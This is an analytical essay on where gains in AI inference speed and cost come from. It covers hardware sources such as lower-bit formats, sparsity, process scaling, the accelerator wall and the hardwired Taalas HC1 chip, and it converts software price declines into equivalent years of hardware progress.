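The factor for number formats is less certain. Going from 32 bits to 8 makes each number four times shorter, and The Next Platform, a technology news site, uses a factor of 4 in its account of the same talk, along with 100 for architecture and 2.5 for process and clock speed. Dally's factor of 16 probably reflects the energy used in multiplication, which grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. His slides list 3.1 picojoules for a 32-bit integer multiplication and 0.2 for an 8-bit one, a ratio of about 16. Number formats therefore account for 20% of the gain if their factor is 4 and 40% if it is 16.

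### What remains of each source

**Number formats.** NVIDIA has since moved from 8 bits to 4, which leaves only two more halvings. If each doubled peak speed, speed would rise fourfold, equal to about three years of progress at NVIDIA's rate of 62% a year. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* describes continued cuts in bit length as implausible.

Chips could still gain from using the same number of bits better. Dally proposes storing the logarithm of each number, which reduces the largest rounding error at 4 bits from 33% to 9%. His group built a small 4-bit test chip that performed 95.6 trillion operations a second per watt, about ten times the H100's 9 trillion. But the H100's figure is for 8 bits, and the test chip ran at very low voltage on inputs that were half zeros. These differences account for much of the tenfold gap.

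**Complex instructions.** Dally puts the energy overhead of each instruction at about 30 picojoules. A simple 16-bit multiply-and-add needs only 1.5 picojoules for the arithmetic, so overhead is 95% of the total. An instruction that multiplies whole matrices of 8-bit numbers uses 160 picojoules for arithmetic, which cuts the overhead to 16%. Eliminating the remaining overhead would let a chip do only 1.19 times as much work for the same energy, so there is little left to gain from more complex instructions.

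**Sparsity.** NVIDIA's chips can skip two of every four weights. Skipping three would double peak throughput again, if models could tolerate it. Dally also suggests skipping zeros in the data that pass through the network. Each change would be another one-time gain.

**Manufacturing process.** Smaller transistors are the most repeatable of the four sources, but they speed up inference much less than they speed up arithmetic. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, models a move from 12 to 3 nanometres. Pure arithmetic becomes 14.5 times faster, because about 6.7 times as many circuits fit on the chip and each runs about 2.2 times faster, but memory bandwidth does not increase. For a language model that spends 26% of its time waiting for memory, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 3.8 times, and the article estimates 2.9 times after allowing for other delays. Moving from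 7 to 3 nanometres gives a speedup of only 1.45 times.

### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff asked how much specialised chips had improved apart from their transistors. They built a model of what a chip's physical resources should allow, using data sheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. The model takes account of the manufacturing process, chip area, clock speed and power limit. They then calculated:

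specialisation return = total gain / gain expected from the chip's physical resources

If a new chip is ten times faster and its transistors should have made it eight times faster, the specialisation return is 1.25.

Bitcoin mining consists of computing one fixed function, SHA-256, as many times as possible. The best ASICs did this about 600,000 times faster per square millimetre of chip than an early CPU, a gain of about 19 doublings. The move from the CPU to the first ASICs accounted for ten of those doublings, better transistors for eight, and improvements in ASIC design for only one.

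Even the eight doublings from transistors were partly a one-time gain, because the first mining ASICs used an old 130-nanometre process. Miners then went from 110 to 28 nanometres in 15 months. Once they had caught up with the newest process, they could improve only as fast as the rest of the industry.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff found similarly low returns in two other mature fields. The neural-network chips in their study were FPGAs (reconfigurable chips), not ASICs.

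| Chips | Total gain in speed | Specialisation return | Projected further gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin ASICs (speed per area) | about 600 | about 2 | 2–20 |
| Video-decoding ASICs | 64 | below 1 for the fastest | 3–130 |
| GPUs running games | 13–16 | 1.0–1.6 | 1.4–2.5 |
| FPGAs running neural networks | 9–24 | up to 6 | 2.1–3.4 |

The last column is their estimate of the "accelerator wall", the gain left before transistors stop improving, which they assumed would happen at 5 nanometres. They got the lower figures by assuming diminishing returns from extra transistors, and the higher ones by assuming that performance keeps rising in proportion to the number of transistors.

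Neural networks had the highest specialisation return, but the evidence covers only four years and about 20 designs. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected the return to level off as the field matured. According to a post on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, returns diminish for two reasons. Some tasks, like cryptocurrency mining, are so simple that designers soon run out of ways to improve the circuit. Others, like graphics, gain mainly from more parallel units, which require more transistors.

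### Progress since 2019

The assumption about 5 nanometres proved too pessimistic, since manufacturers now make chips at 3 nanometres. *Defying Moore* uses figures in which a circuit takes up 36% less area at 3 nanometres than at 5.

NVIDIA's record on neural networks also looks very different from its record on games. The K20X had 7.1 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion. Dividing the thousandfold gain by this elevenfold increase, to remove the contribution of physical resources, leaves about 90-fold. This estimate is rough because it ignores clock speed and power, and counts shorter number formats as specialisation. But it is far above the 1.0 to 1.6 for games, which had no equivalent of replacing 32-bit numbers with 8-bit ones.

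Jouppi and colleagues at Google argue that TPUs "hurdled the Accelerator Wall", citing a 3,600-fold rise in the peak speed of Google's largest systems. Of the 11.8 doublings in that rise, 5.2 came from linking 36 times as many chips, one came from moving from 16 to 8 bits, and the remaining 5.6 came from a 50-fold gain in 16-bit speed per chip.

The 5.2 doublings from extra chips do not count against the accelerator wall, because Fuchs and Wentzlaff measured improvement for a given amount of silicon and power. The gain per chip is better evidence against it, but Jouppi and colleagues attribute that gain mainly to larger and more numerous components, and emphasise that the basic design has hardly changed since the TPU v2. This fits the bitcoin data, where a new kind of chip brought a large gain and later gains came mostly from better components. The TPU's history is therefore stronger evidence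 against Fuchs and Wentzlaff's prediction that progress would soon stall than against their explanation of where progress comes from.

**Faster memory.** Memory bandwidth also jumped once and then grew more slowly. The first TPU used ordinary memory chips. According to Jouppi and colleagues, the TPU v2 raised bandwidth about 30-fold by switching to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Bandwidth then took eight years to rise another tenfold. Other accelerators have adopted the same kind of memory, so few buyers can still make the switch.

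The number of linked chips in Google's largest TPU systems grew from 256 to 1,024, then 4,096, 8,960 and 9,216. The first two increases were fourfold and the last was only 3%. Google built these systems mainly for training, but linking more chips has also helped inference. For example, NVIDIA's move from eight-GPU servers to 72-GPU racks left more memory for users' cached text.

The weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro fill 71% of the memory in a server with eight H200s, but only 4% of the memory in a GB300 rack. A still larger group of GPUs could therefore free at most another 4% of the memory for this model, so this gain is nearly complete for models of today's size. It could be repeated with much larger models, and Dally's 2023 slides already describe a network that joins 256 GPUs.

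### A chip that runs only one model

The most extreme specialisation so far is the HC1, a chip that permanently stores the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Taalas, the Toronto company that designed it, reports more than 17,000 tokens per second per user. AI Central's *Hardwired* puts this at 74 times the speed of NVIDIA's H200 and eight to nine times that of Cerebras, the previous leader on this model.

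The HC1 is fast because it doesn't have to read weights from memory. According to AI Central, a single transistor can store a four-bit weight and perform the multiplication that uses it. Ordinary on-chip memory holds the data that change, such as the cache of earlier tokens, and LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customers can use to adjust the model's behaviour. The chip has 53 billion transistors made on a 6-nanometre process, so none of its lead comes from newer transistors.

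The factor of 74 leaves out several things that matter to a buyer.

**Number format.** A 74-fold lead implies that the H200 produced about 230 tokens a second. At 16 bits, the model's weights fill 16 gigabytes, and the H200's memory bandwidth of 4.8 trillion bytes a second limits it to 300 tokens a second for one request. The H200 may therefore have been running at 16 bits. The HC1 stores its weights at 3 to 6 bits, according to Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, whose author has worked for Taalas as a contractor. With 4-bit weights, the H200's limit would rise to 1,200 tokens a second, and the HC1's lead could fall to as little as 14-fold.

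Speed for a single user is a GPU's weakest point. Taalas tested requests with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At that length, an H200 has enough memory to serve about 1,000 users at once at 8-bit precision. It could then decode up to about 45,000 tokens a second in total, or 45 for each user, according to the roofline model.

If 17,000 tokens a second is the HC1's total output as well as its speed per user, the H200 could in theory produce more than twice as much. The HC1 card draws about 200 watts and the H200 is rated at 700, so the HC1 would produce only about 1.3 times as many tokens per joule. The gap would be wider in practice because a real H200 would fall short of its theoretical limit, and wider still if the HC1 can serve several users at full speed. But the HC1's efficiency lead is probably much closer to 1.3 times than to 74.

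**Length of text.** *From LLM to Silicon* (Ganti and Xu, 2026) calculates that the key-value cache for Llama 3.1 8B takes 128 kilobytes per token at 16 bits, or half that at 8 bits. On-chip memory normally needs six transistors per bit. If the HC1 used 8 billion transistors for weights and all the rest for memory, it would have about 940 megabytes of memory, enough for roughly 14,000 tokens at 8 bits across all its users. The true capacity must be lower. An H200 has room for about two million tokens. Coding agents routinely work with more than 100,000 tokens, so they would not fit on an HC1.

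**Model size.** Llama 3.1 8B is a small model. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta’s Llama 4 Maverick* reports that eight B200s exceeded 1,000 tokens a second per user on a model with 400 billion weights, after software changes had made them four times faster. Taalas has simulated a multi-chip system running DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, at about 12,000 tokens a second per user. The two models differ, but the figures suggest that Taalas's lead on large models is closer to 12 times than to 74 times.

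**Useful life.** A GPU can run a new model as soon as its developer releases it, while Taalas has to manufacture a new chip. Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* (2026) reports that this means changing two metal layers and takes about two months, which is fast for an ASIC. It puts the HC1's cost at 0.75 cents per million tokens, compared with 20 to 49 cents on GPUs. If that cost assumes a three-year life and customers want a new model every year, it could triple to about 2.3 cents. That is still about a ninth of the lowest GPU cost. However, GPUs that serve large batches can cost much less per token than ones set up for speed.

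The HC1 is still a large advance for a buyer who needs very fast answers from a small, stable model. But nobody can repeat this advance in the same form, because once the weights are part of the circuit, there is no weight traffic left to remove. Later versions will have to rely on denser transistors, fewer bits or better links. For example, Assodigitale's *AMD acquisisce la startup Taalas per accelerare l'inferenza dei modelli AI* (2026) reports that Taalas's next chip, the HC2, should hold 20 billion weights instead of the HC1's 8 billion, so a model with a trillion weights would need about 50 chips.

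### Whether new steps will keep arriving

People who think specialisation is nearly exhausted can point to firm limits. A number can't have fewer than one bit, and instruction overhead can't fall below zero. Those who disagree accept these limits but expect engineers to find gains elsewhere.

NVIDIA's past decade shows that one-off gains can add up to a sustained trend. The P100 added 16-bit arithmetic, the V100 added Tensor Cores, the A100 added sparsity and the H100 added 8-bit floating-point numbers. None of these steps could be repeated, but together they helped peak speed double every year. Someone who counted only manufacturing gains in 2012 would have forecast a 2.5-fold improvement over the decade, when the actual improvement was 1,000-fold. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* reports Dally's view that each new processor needs fresh ideas, whereas engineers once relied on smaller and faster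 transistors.

Better chip design may also bring further gains. *Defying Moore* describes a simulated 12-nanometre chip, Galileo, that moves data more efficiently than a GPU. On a set of standard inference tasks, it was 2.5 times faster than NVIDIA's 7-nanometre A100 and 1.4 times faster than the 5-nanometre H100. Nobody has built the chip, and simulations tend to miss problems that appear in real hardware. The smaller lead over the H100 also suggests that it becomes harder to make up for older transistors through better design as newer transistors improve.

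Chipmakers are now looking for gains in how they combine chips. *AMD macht ernst* (2026) reports that NVIDIA paid $20 billion for assets of Groq, whose technology it now offers alongside its GPUs. In August 2026, AMD (2026) announced an agreement to buy Taalas and develop systems that pair its technology with AMD's GPUs. Assodigitale describes an arrangement in which GPUs would process the prompts (prefill) and the specialised chips would generate the answers (decode). This could make decode much faster, but prefill and tool use would then take up most of the remaining time and, by Amdahl's law, limit the next gain.

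The evidence suggests that new steps are likely but irregular. A forecaster can start from a rate that has continued across many generations and add possible steps separately. For example, memory bandwidth on NVIDIA's GPUs has grown by 23% a year. At that rate, decode speed would rise about 2.8-fold in five years, and a single fourfold step in that period would make the total gain 11-fold. The forecast would therefore depend more on whether such a step arrives than on any plausible error in the 23%.

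## Software gains expressed in years of hardware

Inference also gets cheaper when developers get equally good answers from less computation, for example by using a smaller model or a shorter output. Forecasters often convert these software gains into years of hardware progress so they can compare and combine the two. One careful study of prices found a roughly threefold gain per year, which equals about 3.5 years of hardware progress in each calendar year.

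### Holding the task fixed

An evaluator measures hardware gains by running the same model on old and new chips. For software gains, the evaluator keeps the task the same, such as scoring 75% on a science exam, and measures how much less computation or money it takes than before. If a new model reaches that score with a third of the computation, its users benefit as much as if they had run the old model on a chip three times as fast. The formula for hardware gains can then convert the factor of three into years.

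*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was an early comparison of software and hardware gains. It covered areas including chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring and some kinds of machine learning. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Measured in doublings, this means software added roughly six months to a year of hardware progress each year. Rates vary widely for other problems. In a survey reported by MIT News, 43% of algorithm families improved at least as fast as Moore's law on large problems.

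In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI applied the method to neural networks. They found that developers in 2019 could train a network to the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, with 44 times less computation. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. At a two-year doubling time, those seven years of software gains equal about 11 years of hardware progress.

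Later work by Epoch AI estimated a faster rate for image classification, with better algorithms equivalent to doubling computation every nine months. That equals 2.7 years of Moore's law per calendar year, but the 95% interval of 4 to 25 months corresponds to a range of about one to six years. Both estimates are for training.

### Removing competition and hardware from prices

Companies rarely publish how much computation their models use per answer, so most estimates for inference start from prices. But a price also reflects the seller's profit margin and the cost of its chips. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tried to remove both effects.

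The researchers multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Counting tokens matters because reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, can be cheap per token but expensive per answer. The researchers then kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, and estimated how fast the price fell at a constant score. The table shows the yearly factors for GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, and a set of mock questions for AIME, a school mathematics competition.

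| Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Open-weight models, after removing hardware gains | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 90% interval for the row above | 1.5–6.8 | 1.4–7.9 |

Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. On AIME, the drop from 11.7 to 4.7 suggests that much of the overall fall in price came from shrinking margins. To remove hardware gains, Gundlach and colleagues divided 4.7 by 1.43, assuming that the cost of a given amount of computation falls by 30% a year. They attribute the remaining threefold gain to algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one).

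The divisor may be slightly too high. The source cited for it is titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, and a 30% rise in performance per dollar cuts costs by only 23%. The divisor would then be 1.3, leaving a remainder of about 3.5. Using the 49% yearly rise that Epoch AI reports for chips bought since 2023 would leave 3.1. The estimate of about threefold holds in either case.

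The threefold gain depends much more on which models are included. Across all the open-weight models with GPQA Diamond scores, the price at a fixed score fell only 1.2-fold a year. Hardware alone should have lowered it by more than that, which would leave no software gain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were optimising for other things, such as speed. That is plausible, and buyers who care only about price and score would choose the best-value models anyway. But the threefold gain applies to those models, not to the typical one.

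In an earlier post, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues removed hardware gains differently, by comparing what old and new models cost on the same date, when providers were running all of them on current chips. Costs fell about 12-fold a year for open-weight models by one method and 3- to 4-fold by another. Input prices fell almost twice as fast as output prices, so the lower figures probably suit reasoning models better, since they produce a lot of output.

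### Why Epoch AI's estimates range from 9-fold to 900-fold

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. It took several performance levels on each of six benchmarks and fitted a trend to the prices of the cheapest models that reached each level.

Two examples from its data show where the spread comes from. Matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, cost $2.00 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.07 in October 2024, and the fitted trend is a fall of about 9-fold a year. Matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond cost $7.50 in May 2024 and $0.12 in December 2024. This 63-fold fall in seven months is based on only four models, and the fitted trend is nearly 900-fold when extended to a full year.

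The median fall in price also depends on the period, rising from 50-fold to 200-fold a year when Epoch AI dropped all data from before 2024. The analysis uses prices per token and leaves out reasoning models. In one case the price per token fell 400-fold a year while the cost of running the whole test fell 200-fold. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the trend from this earlier analysis less than ideal evidence, partly because developers may have trained their models with these benchmarks in mind. It suggests a fall of very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year instead, which agrees with Gundlach and colleagues.

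Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of achieving a fixed score on five benchmarks fell 13-fold a year. The rate of decline was 75-fold a year when a model first reached a score, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. One explanation they offer is that a company can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. Losing that premium lowers the price only once, so the early rate probably overstates progress in software. However, Epoch AI's 2025 analysis found no clear evidence that falling margins explained the price drops.

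Prices fall much more slowly when tracked for a class of product instead of a fixed score. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, or fell 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. Today's economy models are much better than those of two years ago, and the price per token does not measure that improvement.

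### Why the split between software and hardware depends on the unit

In *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues measured models and processors together instead of using prices. They gave about a million chat and reasoning questions, one at a time, to models small enough to run on a personal computer or workstation. Their main measure is the share of questions a model answers successfully, divided by the average power the processor draws. The table compares the best combination of model and processor in 2023 with the best in 2025. The power figures are calculated from the other two rows.

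| | 2023 | 2025 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral 8x7B | gpt-oss-120b | |
| Processor | NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 | Apple M4 Max | |
| Success rate | 23.2% | 71.3% | 3.1 |
| Average power | 293 watts | 171 watts | 1.7 |
| Success rate per watt | 0.00079 | 0.00418 | 5.3 |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a 3.1-fold gain per watt to the model and a 1.7-fold gain to the hardware. Per joule, the model's gain is still 3.1-fold, but the hardware's rises to 5.9-fold and the total to 18-fold.

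Gains per joule and per watt differ because energy use also depends on how long each answer takes. Suppose two processors both draw 200 watts, but one answers a question in ten seconds and the other in five. They score the same per watt, but the faster one uses half the energy and so scores twice as well per joule. In the study, hardware gains of 5.9 times per joule and 1.7 times per watt imply that answers arrived about 3.4 times faster. Counted in doublings, the model accounts for about two-thirds of the gain per watt and two-fifths of the gain per joule. The gain per joule is the relevant one for an operator who pays for electricity, while watts matter more for a laptop that might overheat.

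The split probably overstates hardware's share of the gain per joule. The 3.1 attributed to the model is the ratio of the two success rates, so any time saved seems to count as a hardware gain. But a model that uses fewer weights per token also answers faster, and that part of the saving comes from software.

Gundlach and colleagues cite the 3.1-fold gain as similar to their own threefold result, but the two are not directly comparable. Their result is a yearly rate, while 3.1-fold over two years is about 1.75-fold a year. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also let the success rate rise instead of holding it fixed. Since that rate can't exceed 100%, further increases in it can multiply the gain by at most another 1.4.

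### Converting software gains into years

At the 37% yearly rate for accelerator speed, a threefold gain equals ln(3) / ln(1.37), or about 3.5 years of hardware progress. That rate suits a saving in computation. The 49% rate for performance per dollar is a closer match for a saving in money, which gives 2.8 years. The table converts the main estimates at both rates.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Includes hardware gains? | Hardware years per calendar year, at 37% | At 49% |
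|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du, economy models | 1.9 | yes | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, software only | 3 | no | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all causes | 5–10 | yes | 5.1–7.3 | 4.0–5.8 |
| Roodman and Bye | 13 | yes | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 median | 50 | yes | 12.4 | 9.8 |

The uncertainty within a single estimate is also large. The 90% interval for the software gain on GPQA Diamond, 1.5 to 6.8, converts to between 1.4 and 6.1 years at the 37% rate.

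Roodman and Bye make a similar conversion when they say AI is getting cheaper six times faster than compute. This implies that computing improved by about 53% a year. But according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, their data on computing end in 2001, so they are comparing AI with the computing progress of an earlier era.

Slower hardware progress would make software gains look larger by this measure. If hardware improved by only 20% a year, the same threefold software gain would equal six years of hardware progress instead of 3.5. Anyone tracking software over time should therefore report the factor itself along with the years.

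### Counting the same gain twice

If software improves threefold in a year and chips improve 1.37-fold, the combined gain is 4.1-fold, equivalent to 4.5 years of hardware progress at that rate. Multiplying the two figures overstates the total if one already includes part of the other's gain.

Roodman and Bye's 13-fold fall in price already reflects cheaper computation, so multiplying it by 1.49 for better chips, to get 19-fold, would count the hardware improvement twice.

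Number formats are harder to separate. Suppose a developer gets a model to run with 4-bit arithmetic without making its answers worse. The H200 has no 4-bit circuits, but the GB300 does. Their peak speeds, in trillions of operations a second, are as follows.

| | H200 | GB300 | Gain from the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit method | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| 4-bit method | 2,000 | 15,000 | 7.5 |
| Gain from the method | 1 | 3 | |

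The full gain is 7.5-fold, which can be divided into 2.5 for the chip and 3 for the method, or credited entirely to the chip. But a forecaster who takes 7.5 from a comparison of chips and 3 from a paper on 4-bit methods will count the factor of three twice and get 22.5. At NVIDIA's usual 62% a year, that error adds 2.3 years of nonexistent progress. Since neither the chip nor the method could have produced the factor of three alone, it is best to list it separately as a joint gain.

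Part of the benefit comes from software and doesn't need a new chip. The method could nearly double decode speed even on an H200, because 4-bit weights are quicker to read from memory.

Memory capacity can also make software gains depend on hardware. At 4 bits, Mixtral's 47 billion weights take up 23.5 gigabytes and just fit in the 24 gigabytes of the Quadro card that Saad-Falcon and colleagues used for 2023. The better model, gpt-oss-120b, has 120 billion weights that need about 60 gigabytes, which is too much for that card but fits in the M4 Max's 128 gigabytes. The 3.1-fold gain credited to the model therefore depended on the newer machine too.

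Price-based estimates of software progress usually include gains from shorter number formats. Gundlach and colleagues explicitly count quantisation as an algorithmic gain in their earlier post. A forecaster who uses such an estimate should combine it with a hardware rate that excludes those gains, such as the rate for 16-bit speed. Software updates for existing chips, like those that made the GB200 1.68 times faster in seven months, also lower the price of tokens, so they don't need a separate factor.

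### Old tasks and new ones

One objection to these conversions is that a gain on a fixed, old task may not carry over to the most capable models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of any given score fell, because developers were using larger models and longer outputs to reach higher scores. On GPQA Diamond, progress was about half as fast when the researchers held the price constant.

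The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this burden will last. In his view, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, helps mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs well. A company can spread the cost of training over all its users, but it has to pay for longer outputs each time it runs the model.

Epoch AI replies that the cost of a new capability doesn't stay high for long. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) adds that the best open models that fit on a consumer GPU trail the leading models by a year or less.

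Prices have also fallen fastest for the highest scores. In Gundlach and colleagues' data for GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year in the top score band and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Measurements on old, easy tasks may understate the gain for recent capabilities, though some of the 31-fold fall probably reflects the disappearance of a price premium on top-scoring models.

Not all progress at the frontier depends on higher spending. At a constant price, progress was about 15% slower on AIME and 19% slower on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, although the second figure comes from only 13 data points. Redwood Research found that AI capabilities doubled about every three months even when it counted only results under strict cost limits. It cautions that AI systems may succeed more often on the cheaper tasks, which would make them look more affordable than they are.

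The reply is convincing for capabilities that already exist. However, Epoch AI notes that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle in other uses, so the cost of reliable work may fall more slowly than the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. The reply is less convincing for capabilities that no model has yet, because developers may spend the savings on larger models and longer outputs.

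Suppose the first AI system that can do a certain job costs $50,000 to run. After two years, the job will cost $500 if the cost falls tenfold a year, or $2,000 if it falls fivefold a year. A forecaster can use these rates to estimate when the job will become affordable, but not to estimate what the first system to do a harder job will cost.
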